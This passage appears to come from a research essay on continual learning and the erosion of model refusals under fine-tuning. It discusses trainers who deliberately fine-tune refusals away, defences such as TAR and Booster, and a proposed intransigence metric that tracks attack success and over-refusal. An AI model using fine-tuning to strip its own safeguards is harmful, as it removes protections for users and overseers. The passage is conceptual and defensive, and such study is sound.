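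Continual-learning research usually assumes that whoever trains the model wants to keep its old skills. This assumption often fails for safety, because a customer or someone who downloads an open model may not care about refusals or may want to remove them.

Fine-tuning on the same data with the same settings produces the same weight updates whether or not the customer wants the model to keep refusing harmful requests. A customer's indifference to safety therefore doesn't require a new explanation of why safety erodes. A customer's opposition to refusals affects the cause only if it changes the training, for example if the customer adds compliant answers to harmful requests.

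Replay and gradient projection work only if the trainer cooperates. To protect refusal from a trainer who wants to remove it, developers would have to make it hard to remove before they release the model. Alssum and colleagues cite TAR and Booster, two methods that simulate harmful fine-tuning in advance and try to counteract it. Continual-learning researchers have also considered hostile training. De Lange and colleagues warn that someone who controls the incoming data could exploit the temporary collapses they found. But preserving an old skill against a determined trainer is harder than preserving it during ordinary learning.

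Finally, developers sometimes need to change a safety rule. They may decide that a model should answer some medical questions it used to refuse, or discover a new kind of misuse that it should refuse. A method that perfectly preserved the old behaviour would prevent both changes. This is the stability-plasticity dilemma again, except that the developer wants to revise an old behaviour as well as add a new one.

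Chaudhry and colleagues' measure of intransigence could help with this. They compare a network's accuracy on its newest task with that of a reference network trained on all the tasks together:

I_k = reference network's accuracy on task k − continually trained network's accuracy on task k

For safety, the reference model could be trained on the customer's data together with examples of the current safety rules. Researchers would compare the fine-tuned model with this reference, measuring attack success rate and over-refusal separately. The fine-tuned model would do badly if it kept outdated refusals or lost ones that still applied, but it would not be penalised for losing the original model's faults. Training a reference model for every customer would be expensive, but Chaudhry and colleagues allow approximations. The comparison would not show why a refusal disappeared, because the same update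 can remove both an outdated refusal and a necessary one.
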